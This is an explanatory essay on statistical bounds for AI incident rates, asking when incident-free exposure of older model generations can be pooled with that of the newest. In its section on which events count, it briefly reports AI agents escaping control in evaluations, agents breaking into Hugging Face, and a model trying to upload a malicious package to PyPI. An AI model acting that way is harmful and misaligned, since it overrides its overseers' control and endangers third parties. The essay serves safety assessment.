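# Pooling incident-free exposure across successive AI model generations

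## What a record without incidents can show

When a system runs for a long time without a serious incident, its operators gain some evidence that it is safe. Statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is if the system stays the same, but AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones. Suppose a company has offered AI models for several years without a serious incident. Older, weaker models did most of that work, and the company now releases a stronger one. A safety team, regulator or insurer has to decide whether the older models' incident-free hours count as evidence about the new one.

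Developers already cite incident-free records in their safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes a section headed "Experience with prior models" in its argument about sabotage by AI. Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that much of the company's confidence in its model Claude Opus 4.6 came from its similarity in training and behaviour to earlier models, which had been widely used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. The article added that this continuity may not last forever.

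An *incident* is an event of a stated kind and severity whose rate someone wants to limit, such as the destruction of a customer's data without permission. A *generation* is one model release, treated as a single system; generation 1 is the oldest and generation G is the current one. *Exposure*, written T, is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in a suitable unit such as system-years, tasks or miles. Hours in which a model had no access to customer data add nothing to the exposure for data destruction. *Hazard*, written λ, is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, so a hazard of 0.01 per system-year means an average of one incident per hundred system-years. A *prior* is a probability distribution for someone's beliefs about the hazard before they look at the record.

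### The zero-incident bound

Take a single system whose hazard is constant and whose incidents occur independently of one another. Cut the exposure T into m small slices. Each slice passes without an incident with probability of about 1 − λT/m, and all of them do so with probability (1 − λT/m)^m. As the slices shrink, this expression approaches

P(no incidents) = exp(−λT).

With 100 units of exposure, a system with a hazard of 0.01 has a 37% chance of a clean record, which makes a clean record unremarkable. At a hazard of 0.05 the chance is below 1%. The zero-incident bound is the hazard at which the chance falls to exactly 5%. Setting exp(−λT) = 0.05 and solving for λ gives

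λ = −ln(0.05)/T = 2.996/T, or about 3/T.

A hundred clean units therefore support a bound of 0.03 incidents per unit. For another confidence level C, the numerator becomes −ln(1 − C), which is 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The standards organisation ASTM gives the same expression in its *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2009).

When use comes in separate demands, such as tasks or requests, the natural quantity is p, the probability of failure on demand. The chance of n clean demands is (1 − p)^n, so the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). ASTM tabulates this bound as 0.259 for 10 demands, 0.0295 for 100 and 0.0030 for 1,000. The approximation 3/n is already close at 100 demands. Physicians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it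 for more than 30 patients, to remind surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero that the true rate could be higher. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and showed that, if the true harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 clean trials to keep the chance of a false certification below 5%.

Whether exposure is measured in hours or demands can matter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave the example of flight-control computers. Dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. A similar choice would arise for an AI agent that does most of its risky work when it first receives access to a system.

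Poor detection is one of two practical faults that make the bound too low. If monitoring misses a fraction θ of incidents, ASTM divides the bound by 1 − θ, so a company that notices only half of its incidents should report 6/T instead of 3/T. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, therefore recommends that readers of any "zero events" claim check how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

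Dependence between demands can also weaken the evidence from a clean record. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled software whose failures come in clusters. In their extreme case, every demand repeats the outcome of the one before, so if each demand has probability p of failure, the chance of a clean run of any length is 1 − p. If p is 1%, the software has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 demands, compared with about 0.004% if the demands were independent. Ten thousand near-identical requests to an AI model may likewise provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent ones.

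### The Bayesian version

The 95% in the zero-incident bound means that if the hazard were above 3/T, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Saying that the hazard has a 95% probability of being below 3/T is a different claim, and it requires a prior.

A convenient prior for a hazard is the gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a incidents in b units of exposure. Its mean is a/b. After T further units without an incident, Bayes' theorem gives a gamma distribution with parameters a and b + T, whose mean is a/(b + T). If an assessor starts with a = 1 and b = 100, a mean hazard of 0.01, and then sees 100 units without an incident, the mean falls to 0.005 and the 95% limit is 3/200, or 0.015. A flat prior, which gives every hazard the same weight, corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and its 95% limit is 3/T, the same as the classical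 bound. An assessor who accepts the flat prior may therefore say that the hazard has a 95% probability of being below the classical bound. The mean under that prior is 1/T, a third of the bound, and is the figure to use in estimating how many incidents to expect.

With no incidents in the data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case that closely resembles the AI one. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Then 167 patients receive a new agent without a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%. The paper then uses a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk, with a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. The limit falls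 to 0.11%. This sixteenfold reduction comes from including experience with the old agent in the prior, not from data on the new one.

Using a prior meant to represent having no information does not settle the matter either. Winkler and colleagues compared several such priors and found that, with 10 clean trials, the 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 0.238 depending on the prior.

### An even chance of another clean run

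A decision-maker often cares less about λ than about whether the next stretch of use will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini answered that question for software. Under the flat prior, the hazard after a clean record has the probability density T·exp(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t units over that density gives

P(no incident in the next t) = ∫ exp(−λt) · T·exp(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

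A system that has run for x hours without failure has an even chance of running for another x hours without failure. For a 95% chance, the past record must be 19 times as long as the future period, so a company that wants to be 95% sure of one more year without failure needs a record of 19 such years at the same level of use. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, called this a weak conclusion and pointed out that it describes the most favourable situation, in which nothing has failed.

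Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. For other values of a, with b close to zero, the chance of repeating the clean run is (1/2)^a, which is about 71% for a = 1/2 and 25% for a = 2. Better-informed priors can raise this chance much further, but then the confidence comes mostly from the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor has watched 1,000 failure-free hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing, close to the 50% that the conclusion requires.

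### Which events count

All of these calculations assume a record with no incidents, but whether a record has none depends on how "incident" is defined. Under a broad definition, AI systems have had many. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which counted 149 documented harm incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and legal thresholds for reporting are high. AI use also grew over the same years, and without a figure for exposure, nobody can tell from the counts whether the risk per task rose or fell.

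A narrower definition of an incident can greatly reduce the count. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists 22 incidents in which AI agents escaped control, only one of them in deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that turned out to have a path to public services. A company that counts only incidents in deployment could report a clean record despite several in its own tests. If it also counts incidents in testing, it should add the hours of testing to its exposure.

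A record also needs to state the severity of incidents, as was shown in July 2026 when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Observers can disagree about the severity of the same events. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and judged the behaviour more serious than anything of the kind in its earlier system cards, the reports it issues with new models. In one case Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Yet the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in its entry *Anthropic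 Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), found that no actual harm had occurred and filed the news as a "hazard". The monitor uses "hazard" to mean a situation that could plausibly lead to harm, not the rate λ defined above.

Defining incidents more narrowly makes a clean record easier to obtain but less useful. Kaur notes that the scoring rule defines the event and therefore its rate, so a stricter judge who also flags borderline outputs will find a higher rate. When the event is rare, a clean record barely distinguishes a good system from a bad one. For example, 520 clean trials multiply the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. A clean record is least informative about the most severe events, which developers most want to rule out.

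A company also has to define the class before it looks at its log. If it defines the class afterwards so that nothing in the log falls inside it, the 5% error rate no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement explicit for a related problem, the chance that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The paper's guarantee requires a rule that decides whether an output is a failure, and a fixed distribution of the tasks the system will receive in deployment.

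### One hazard for the whole record

The step from exp(−λT) to 3/T uses a single λ from the first hour to the last. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards agency's engineering handbook, points out that the exponential is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate. Where the rate changes, the handbook suggests joining together periods that each have a constant rate of their own. For a series of AI models the natural periods are the generations. If generation g has hazard λ_g and exposure T_g, then

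P(no incidents) = exp(−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λ_G T_G)).

A clean record now limits the sum in the brackets to about 3. Dividing that limit by total exposure gives a limit on the average hazard, weighted by each generation's use. The current model has been used least, so it has little weight in that average, and its own hazard could be well above the average.

We can expect a new model to differ from its predecessor because it has new training and new abilities, and because customers give it harder tasks and wider permissions. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that the reliability of software is always its reliability in a particular environment. They also warned that forecasting from older products adds uncertainty about whether the new product belongs to the same population. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and they saw no upper limit to the damage a bad repair might do. The only way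 they could find to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by it.

### A four-generation example

An invented example helps compare the ways of handling this problem. A developer has released four generations of a model, with a combined exposure of 1,000 units, which could be system-years. None has had an incident of the class the developer defined in advance.

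| Generation | Exposure | 95% bound from its own exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 400 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.015 |
| 4 (current) | 100 | 0.030 |

The developer knows the least about its newest model and the most about the one it no longer sells. For generation 4, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.030 if only that generation's exposure counts, and 0.003 if all 1,000 units of exposure count.

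The record cannot show which of these figures is right. Suppose all four generations have a hazard of 0.001. The sum λ₁T₁ + … + λ₄T₄ is then 1, and the chance of a thousand units without an incident is 37%. Now suppose instead that the first three models were too weak to cause an incident of this class, and that generation 4 has a hazard of 0.01. The sum and the chance are the same, but the current model is ten times as dangerous.

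## Adding up the exposure of all generations

The simplest way to use an old record is to assume that every generation has the same hazard and add up the exposure. Statisticians call this *complete pooling*. In the four-generation example, pooling all 1,000 units lowers the current model's 95% bound from 0.030 to 0.0030.

A tutorial from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, illustrates the assumption with the batting records of 18 baseball players. Complete pooling assumes that all 18 have the same chance of a hit. After 45 at-bats each, the estimate of that chance is 27%, with an 80% probability that it lies between 25% and 29%. The interval is narrow because it draws on 810 at-bats, but it is a poor guide to individual players. For example, Roberto Clemente got a hit in 127 of his remaining 367 at-bats that season, or 35%.

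In a record with no incidents, every generation has the same observed rate, zero, whatever its hazard. Baseball players, by contrast, get enough hits for a statistician to see that some bat better than others. Oil & Gas Journal's *Pipeline Failure Rates-1* proposes a method for combining failure data from several pipeline systems, including a test of whether the systems are similar enough to pool. A test that compares failure rates can't detect differences between generations when none has failed, so the case for a shared hazard has to come from outside the record.

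### Why developers would want to pool

Showing that a rare event is rare enough takes a very large amount of exposure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars that assumed a constant rate of fatal accidents. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality. Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when the paper appeared. A company that reset its count at every software update might never reach the target.

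Pooling also leaves little room for dispute, because a regulator can check total exposure against a company's logs. Discounting the older hours would require someone to choose the size of the discount. If the generations share the same hazard, ignoring the older hours also wastes useful evidence.

### When the generations share a hazard

Electronics engineers routinely add up exposure across identical parts. A NASA (2023) workshop presentation describes 231 parts that each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, which makes 231,000 device-hours. At 90% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.3/231,000, or about one failure per 100,000 device-hours. The parts are of one type and go through the same test, so an hour on one part counts the same as an hour on any other. The same reasoning applies to a single AI model running on thousands of servers.

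Whether exposure from all generations can be added in full depends on the class of incident. If the incident is a leak of customer files through a fault in the company's storage system, and the fault has nothing to do with which model the customer is using, all 1,000 units count in full. If the incident is an AI agent deleting files without permission, a new release can change the hazard.

A safeguard that stays the same might keep the hazard steady even as the model changes. Zhao and colleagues consider this argument for self-driving cars, whose driving software is retrained while road tests continue. A simple safety system that stops the car could keep the overall failure rate roughly constant and much lower than that of the driving software alone. They accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software changes the set of failures that the safety system has to catch.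 They also mention an earlier study in which the accident rate of self-driving cars appeared constant over time, but they do not think it justifies assuming a constant rate. The same doubt applies to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a company runs its AI agents. Even if four generations have worked in the same sandbox without escaping, the fourth may be the first that is capable of finding a way out.

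Complete pooling also requires the same kind of use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new operating area, with 90% prior confidence that the move does not make it less safe. The vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in the new area without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises confidence in its safety from 0.844 to about 0.899, and by then the gain is levelling off. Complete pooling would count each old scenario the same as a new one.

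### Effective exposure

Now suppose that each generation has r times the hazard of the one before it. The factor r is the *growth ratio*. If the current model's hazard is λ_G, the previous model's was λ_G/r, the one before that had λ_G/r², and in general

λ_g = λ_G / r^(G−g).

Substituting these hazards into the formula for a clean record over several generations gives

P(no incidents) = exp(−λ_G × E), where E = Σ T_g / r^(G−g).

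The *effective exposure* E is the current model's exposure plus that of the older models, with each older unit converted into the amount of current-model exposure that would be equally informative. The correct 95% bound on the current hazard is therefore 2.996/E.

If hazard triples with each generation, the four-generation example gives

E = 100 + 200/3 + 300/9 + 400/27 = 100 + 66.7 + 33.3 + 14.8 = 214.8.

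Generation 1 supplied 400 of the 1,000 units of exposure but adds less than 15 to the effective exposure. Its hazard was 1/27 of the current model's, so it would probably have had no incidents even if the current model were quite dangerous. The correct bound is 0.0139, and the pooled bound of 0.0030 is too low by a factor of 4.7.

| Growth ratio r | Effective exposure | Correct 95% bound | Pooled bound of 0.0030 is | True confidence in the pooled bound |
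|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4,900 | 0.0006 | 4.9 times too high | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0030 | correct | 95% |
| 1.5 | 485 | 0.0062 | 2.1 times too low | 77% |
| 2 | 325 | 0.0092 | 3.1 times too low | 62% |
| 3 | 214.8 | 0.0139 | 4.7 times too low | 47% |
| 10 | 123.4 | 0.0243 | 8.1 times too low | 31% |

Pooling understates the current risk whenever hazard has been rising, even if it has not risen by the same factor each time. E weights each older unit of exposure by λ_g/λ_G, its generation's hazard as a fraction of the current one. If every older generation was safer than the current model, these weights are below 1, so E is smaller than the total exposure T, and the correct bound, 2.996/E, is larger than the pooled bound, 2.996/T. The error is limited because E cannot fall below the current model's own exposure. In the example, the correct bound is therefore at most 0.030, and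 the pooled bound is at most ten times too low.

Chip makers use a similar conversion when they test parts at high temperatures to make them fail sooner. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* defines "equivalent device hours" as the number of parts times the hours of testing times an acceleration factor. An hour at 125°C counts as 77 hours at 55°C, and an hour at 150°C counts as 258. Renesas, another chip maker, combines several tests by multiplying each test's hours by its own factor. When hazard is rising, an hour on an older AI model is like an hour at a temperature below the one of interest, so its factor is below 1.

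Chip makers can calculate their factors from the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to the speed of a physical or chemical process. The result is still sensitive to the activation energy they assume. Analog Devices assumes 0.7 electronvolts, and a value of 0.6 would cut its factor from 77 to about 42. AI developers have no such equation for r, and they cannot determine its value from the clean record alone.

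### If hazard is falling

With r = 1/2, each generation is half as hazardous as the one before, and the effective exposure rises to 100 + 400 + 1,200 + 3,200 = 4,900. Generation 1 was eight times as hazardous as generation 4, the current model, so its 400 clean units are as informative as 3,200 on generation 4. The correct bound is 0.0006, so the pooled bound is too cautious.

A developer that is sure hazard has not risen can safely use the pooled bound, even if it doesn't know whether hazard has stayed level or fallen. Zhao and colleagues reach a matching result for self-driving cars, where the old version's miles count in full if an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

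To claim the full 4,900 units, the developer would have to show that its earlier models really were up to eight times as dangerous as its current one, and it could not show this from a record in which they caused no incidents. The assumption also has the odd consequence that the current model looks safer if the developer believes its earlier models were more dangerous.

Hazard can rise and fall across generations. Suppose generation 1 was twice as hazardous as the current model, while generations 2 and 3 were half as hazardous. The effective exposure is then 800 + 150 + 100 + 100 = 1,150, so the pooled bound is slightly higher than it needs to be, even though hazard doubled at the latest release. This is only because the most hazardous model also had the most use. If generation 1 had also been half as hazardous as the current model, the effective exposure would be 550 and the pooled bound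 would be too low by a factor of 1.8.

### What 95% confidence becomes

The error can also be expressed as a loss of confidence. The pooled bound is −ln(0.05)/T. If the current model's hazard is exactly at that bound, the chance of a clean record is

exp(ln(0.05) × E/T) = 0.05^(E/T),

so the true confidence is 1 − 0.05^(E/T). When the generations share one hazard, E equals T and the confidence is 95%, as stated. When r = 3, E/T is 0.2148 and the confidence is about 47%.

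Suppose 100 developers each have the exposures in the example and a current model whose hazard is exactly 0.0030. If their older models had the same hazard, about 5 of them would have clean records. If hazard had tripled with each generation, about 53 would. With the same tripling, 28 would still have clean records if the current model's hazard were 0.006, twice the bound, and about 12 would if it were 0.01. Every developer with a clean record would report 95% confidence that its current model's hazard was no higher than 0.0030.

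Pooling distorts forecasts in the same way. Under the flat prior, the chance that the current model gets through another t units without an incident is E/(E + t), where E is the effective exposure. Pooling uses total exposure instead, which gives generation 4 a 91% chance of getting through its next 100 units without an incident. The correct chance with r = 3 is 68%. Over the next 1,000 units, the developer would expect one incident based on the pooled record, but 4.7 based on the correct calculation.

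A developer that pools can also improve its figures without learning much about its newest model. If it keeps generation 1 on sale and logs another 4,000 clean units with it, the pooled bound falls from 0.0030 to 0.0006. With r = 3, those units count as only about 148 units on generation 4, and the correct bound falls from 0.0139 to 0.0083. The pooled bound therefore goes from 4.7 times too low to almost 14 times too low. Without the extra generation 1 units, the developer would need about 785 more clean units on generation 4 to bring the correct bound down to 0.0030.

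### The effect of growing use

In the example, the oldest model has the most exposure. For a fast-growing business, the pattern may be the reverse. Suppose the four generations have 10, 40, 200 and 750 units. The total is still 1,000, but with r = 3 the effective exposure is now

750 + 200/3 + 40/9 + 10/27 = 821.5.

The pooled bound is too low by a factor of only 1.2, and its true confidence is 91%.

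The difference comes from the age of the exposure. In the original example, the average unit comes from a model two generations old, so when r is close to 1, each 1% of growth in hazard per generation makes the pooled bound about 2% too low. In the growing business, the average unit is only 0.31 generations old, so the same growth makes the bound about 0.3% too low.

If each generation of a developer's models gets k times as much use as the one before, the total exposure is at most k/(k − 1) times that of the newest generation. The pooled bound therefore cannot be too low by more than this factor, however fast hazard rises. The factor is 1.33 when use quadruples with each generation and 2 when it doubles.

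Use of AI has grown at this sort of pace. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, other companies' software exchanges with Google's models. The number rose from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, a factor of about 4.6. If Google had released one model a year and moved all its customers to it, complete pooling would have been fairly accurate by the end of each model's year.

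Google releases models much faster than that. It released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, three new systems in about five weeks. Traffic grew 40% in the latest quarter. Even if a single new model took over all the traffic every quarter, k would be only 1.4 and the limit on the error would be 3.5.

The strongest models may also account for less of the growth in use than the totals suggest. Rijo reports that free users of the Gemini app have had access only to Flash-Lite since October 9, while Argon is available to consumers only on paid plans. Google at first restricted Carbon, which its chief executive called its strongest frontier model, to a group of trusted cyber defenders. A count of a billion monthly users is therefore a poor measure of exposure to the newest and most capable systems. Google also says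 people increasingly ask the app to carry out complex, multi-step tasks. A million tokens of such work may offer more chances for an incident than a million tokens of ordinary conversation.

### The day of release

Growth in use helps least when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because almost all the exposure then comes from older models. When the new model replaces its predecessor as the current model, each unit of that exposure becomes one generation further from the current model, so the effective exposure falls by a factor of r while the total stays the same. If hazard has been rising, the pooled bound on release day is too low by at least a factor of r, however quickly use has grown.

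In the growing business, the three older generations had a total of 250 units of exposure when generation 4 came out. With r = 3, these count as 71.5 units of current exposure, so the pooled bound was too low by a factor of 3.5. That factor fell to 1.2 only after generation 4 had logged its 750 units. In the original example, the 900 older units counted as 114.8, and the factor on release day was 7.8.

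Google offers Gemini 4 Neon for complex coding and analysis, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). By December 4, about 16 days after its launch, it had processed 100 trillion tokens for customers' software, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). At 32 billion tokens a minute, Google's models together handle that many in a little over two days. Interpolating linearly between Rijo's quarterly figures gives roughly 9 quadrillion tokens for the whole family over the preceding year, so Neon's exposure was about 1% of the family's. A bound based on Neon's use alone would be about ninety times as high as one based on all the traffic.

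Still, 100 trillion tokens in 16 days is a lot of use. If none of it led to an incident of a given class, and monitoring would have caught one, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 3 incidents per 100 trillion tokens from this model's exposure alone. A popular model can build a useful record for moderately rare incidents within weeks. Developers need the older exposure mainly for the period before that and for the rarest incidents, and in both cases the result depends heavily on what they assume about r.

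Aviation lets the use of a new aircraft type grow with the evidence for its safety. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a type may eventually make 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. That is too little evidence to cover the type's whole lifetime, so regulators at first need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without failure then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction over a limited future period.

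The aviation argument works because every stage adds flights by the same type of aircraft. An AI developer can also release a model in stages, but each new model starts again from a reduced effective exposure. In the growing business with r = 3, generation 4 starts with 71.5 effective units. Under the flat prior, it has an 88% chance of getting through its first 10 units without an incident and a 9% chance of getting through all 750.

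Rapid growth also makes exposure in the coming period much larger than all past exposure. Even if all four generations had the same hazard, so that pooling was exactly right, 250 units without an incident would imply only a 25% chance that the next 750 would also be incident-free.

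## Giving older exposure less weight, or none

A developer that doesn't trust its older models as a guide to the newest one can leave them out of the calculation. Under *no pooling*, only generation 4's own 100 clean units count, and the 95% bound stays at 0.030. Viele, Berry and colleagues (2014), in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, call no pooling and full pooling the "fence-posts" of borrowing from old data. Methods that give old data partial weight fall between them.

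Without pooling, the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the older models. The bound of 0.030 is valid whether hazard rose tenfold or fell by half across the generations, because the hazards of generations 1 to 3 don't appear in the calculation. An auditor has to check only the current model's log. But the developer starts with no exposure at every release, and if the generations do share a hazard, it reports a bound ten times higher than its evidence warrants.

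### The longest record one model can build

Suppose generation 4 gets 25 units of use a month. Its bound improves every day, so it is best on the last day in service.

| Time in service | Exposure | Best 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 | 0.12 |
| 4 months | 100 | 0.030 |
| 12 months | 300 | 0.010 |
| 40 months | 1,000 | 0.0030 |

The developer would have to keep one model in service for more than three years to match the pooled bound of 0.0030. If it replaces its model every four months, no model's bound falls below 0.030, and replacing models every two months doubles that figure. Growth in use lowers the bound, but slowly. If each generation after generation 4 gets twice as much use as the one before, generation 8 is the first with a bound below 0.0030.

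Forecasts are just as weak. If use is steady, a model halfway through its service life has only an even chance of finishing without an incident under the flat prior. The chance reaches 95% only after 95% of the model's lifetime exposure, which for a model in service for four months is about six days before it retires.

### What counts as a new version

An analyst who doesn't pool across generations still adds up exposure within each one. This assumes that the hazard stays constant from a model's first day to its last, so someone has to decide which changes reset the count to zero.

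Zhao and colleagues assume that a finalised self-driving car has a constant failure rate in unchanging conditions. They allow the rate to change after a new software architecture, a thorough retraining of a machine-learning component or a move to another country. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) takes the stricter view that the probability of failure is certain to stay the same only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. This is why engineers traditionally avoid changing the critical functions of safety-critical systems.

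The clearest reason to discount older exposure is a new training run, which gives the model new weights. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, also changes the weights, and even a little could affect the behaviour that leads to an incident. A new tool does not change the weights but may let the model do something it could not do before. Removing a filter or a human approval step lets more of the model's mistakes reach customers.

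A sensible rule is to reset the count when a change could raise the hazard for the class of incident in question, whatever the developer names the new version. Each class has its own count, so a new web-browsing tool might reset the count for leaked passwords but not the count for storage faults. The developer has to set the rule, like the definition of an incident, before looking at the log. Otherwise it could pick whichever rule gave it the longest incident-free stretch.

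Developers who keep detailed logs can later change how much weight they give older exposure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes logging each decision by a car's safety monitor with the software version and the driving conditions. One slice of the log might cover version 5.2 in dry urban daytime traffic at 10 to 15 metres per second, with driving in another speed band in a different slice. An AI developer could similarly log the model version, tools, permissions and safeguards for each task.

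Early use also has to resemble later use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter, and point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. An AI model's first users may be vetted customers who supervise it closely, in which case their incident-free hours could understate the hazard in general use. They may also be security researchers who push the model harder than anyone else will, and their hours could overstate it. Strictly speaking, opening the model to everyone is a change of use, and the count of incident-free hours should start again.

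### Releasing a model in stages

A developer whose count of incident-free use has gone back to zero can limit the damage by starting with a small deployment and expanding it as the count grows. Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast such a deployment can expand, using self-driving cars as their example. They calculated the chance of no accident over a stated amount of future use, rather than a bound on the accident rate.

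In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor supplies one number, P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident, so that its hazard is exactly zero. The assessor doesn't have to say how the remaining probability, 1 − P, is spread over other hazard values, because the calculation uses the spread that gives the worst result.

Suppose a faulty system would have had a chance x of getting through the past record without an incident. If the coming period has k times as much use as the past record, the faulty system gets through that too with probability x^k. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a clean future is then

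[P + (1 − P) × x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) × x].

The worst case is the value of x that minimizes this expression. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the minimum is 95%, at an x of about 0.7. The worst-case system therefore had about a 70% chance of producing the clean record and has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through the next period. A much more dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a much safer one would probably not fail soon.

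The paper tabulates the P that an assessor needs for 95% confidence in various amounts of future use. The results for generation 4, which has 100 clean units, are as follows.

| Prior probability of zero hazard | Future use supported, as a multiple of past use | For generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.04 | 4 units |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 20 units |
| 0.82 | 1 | 100 units |
| 0.92 | 5 | 500 units |
| 0.95 | 100 | 10,000 units |

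The flat prior supports about 5 units. Most of the difference between 5 and 500 units comes from the assessor's initial belief. In the bottom row, the assessor needs almost as much confidence before seeing the record as afterwards.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, 5 vehicles operate for 24 months without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, that supports another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same 5 vehicles. If a factory then adds 10 vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last about 10 months. Adding 3 vehicles a month for the first year and 10 a month after that keeps the period covered above 15 months.

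An AI developer could plan a release in the same way. With k = 5 and one clean unit, it could expand by 5 units, then 30, then 180, then 1,080, which would take the total past 1,000 in four stages. Clean use can only raise the probability that the hazard is zero, so the assessor would have at least 92% confidence that all four stages would be clean. If each stage took a month, however, the four stages would fill the service life of a model that the developer replaces after four months. Each stage would also need the same mix of users and tasks as the one before.

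The developer can't use the formula to justify the first unit, because five times a record of zero is zero. That justification has to come from tests and other evidence from before the release.

It has to justify P as well. Bishop and colleagues think zero hazard can be plausible for a simple, well-verified safety monitor on a factory crane or a mining truck, but not for a car in ordinary traffic. They recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. For an AI model, zero hazard is easiest to defend when the model isn't capable of causing the incident, so the defence weakens as models become more capable.

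For complex systems, the paper suggests replacing zero with a very low probability of failure. An assessor who sets this threshold at 1 in 1,000 and never updates it would still predict failures at that rate after a billion clean demands. A single incident rules out zero hazard and removes all the confidence based on it. Because the method assumes an unchanging system, it applies to frequently updated cars only for the short periods between upgrades, unless the manufacturer can show that an upgrade has not reduced safety.

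### Counting old exposure at a fraction

An assessor who thinks that old exposure is worth something, but less than new exposure, can give it a weight between 0 and 1. Statisticians who run clinical trials have a standard tool for this, the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, developed for reusing data from earlier studies. It takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning their probability as a function of the unknown quantity, and raises it to a power a. For an old record of T_old units without an incident, this gives

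[exp(−λT_old)]^a = exp(−λ × aT_old).

Weighting the old exposure by *a* therefore has the same effect as counting a fraction *a* of it. Trial patients can be treated in a similar way. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), *N* old patients with weight *a* count as about *aN* patients.

In the four-generation example, the older models have 900 units of exposure between them. Giving that exposure a weight of 0.1 results in 190 effective units and a bound of 0.016. A weight of 0.5 results in 550 effective units and a bound of 0.0054.

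The generations can also have different weights. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for clinical trials, describes power priors with a separate weight for each earlier source. If the assessor halves the weight with each step back, the effective exposure is

100 + 200/2 + 300/4 + 400/8 = 325,

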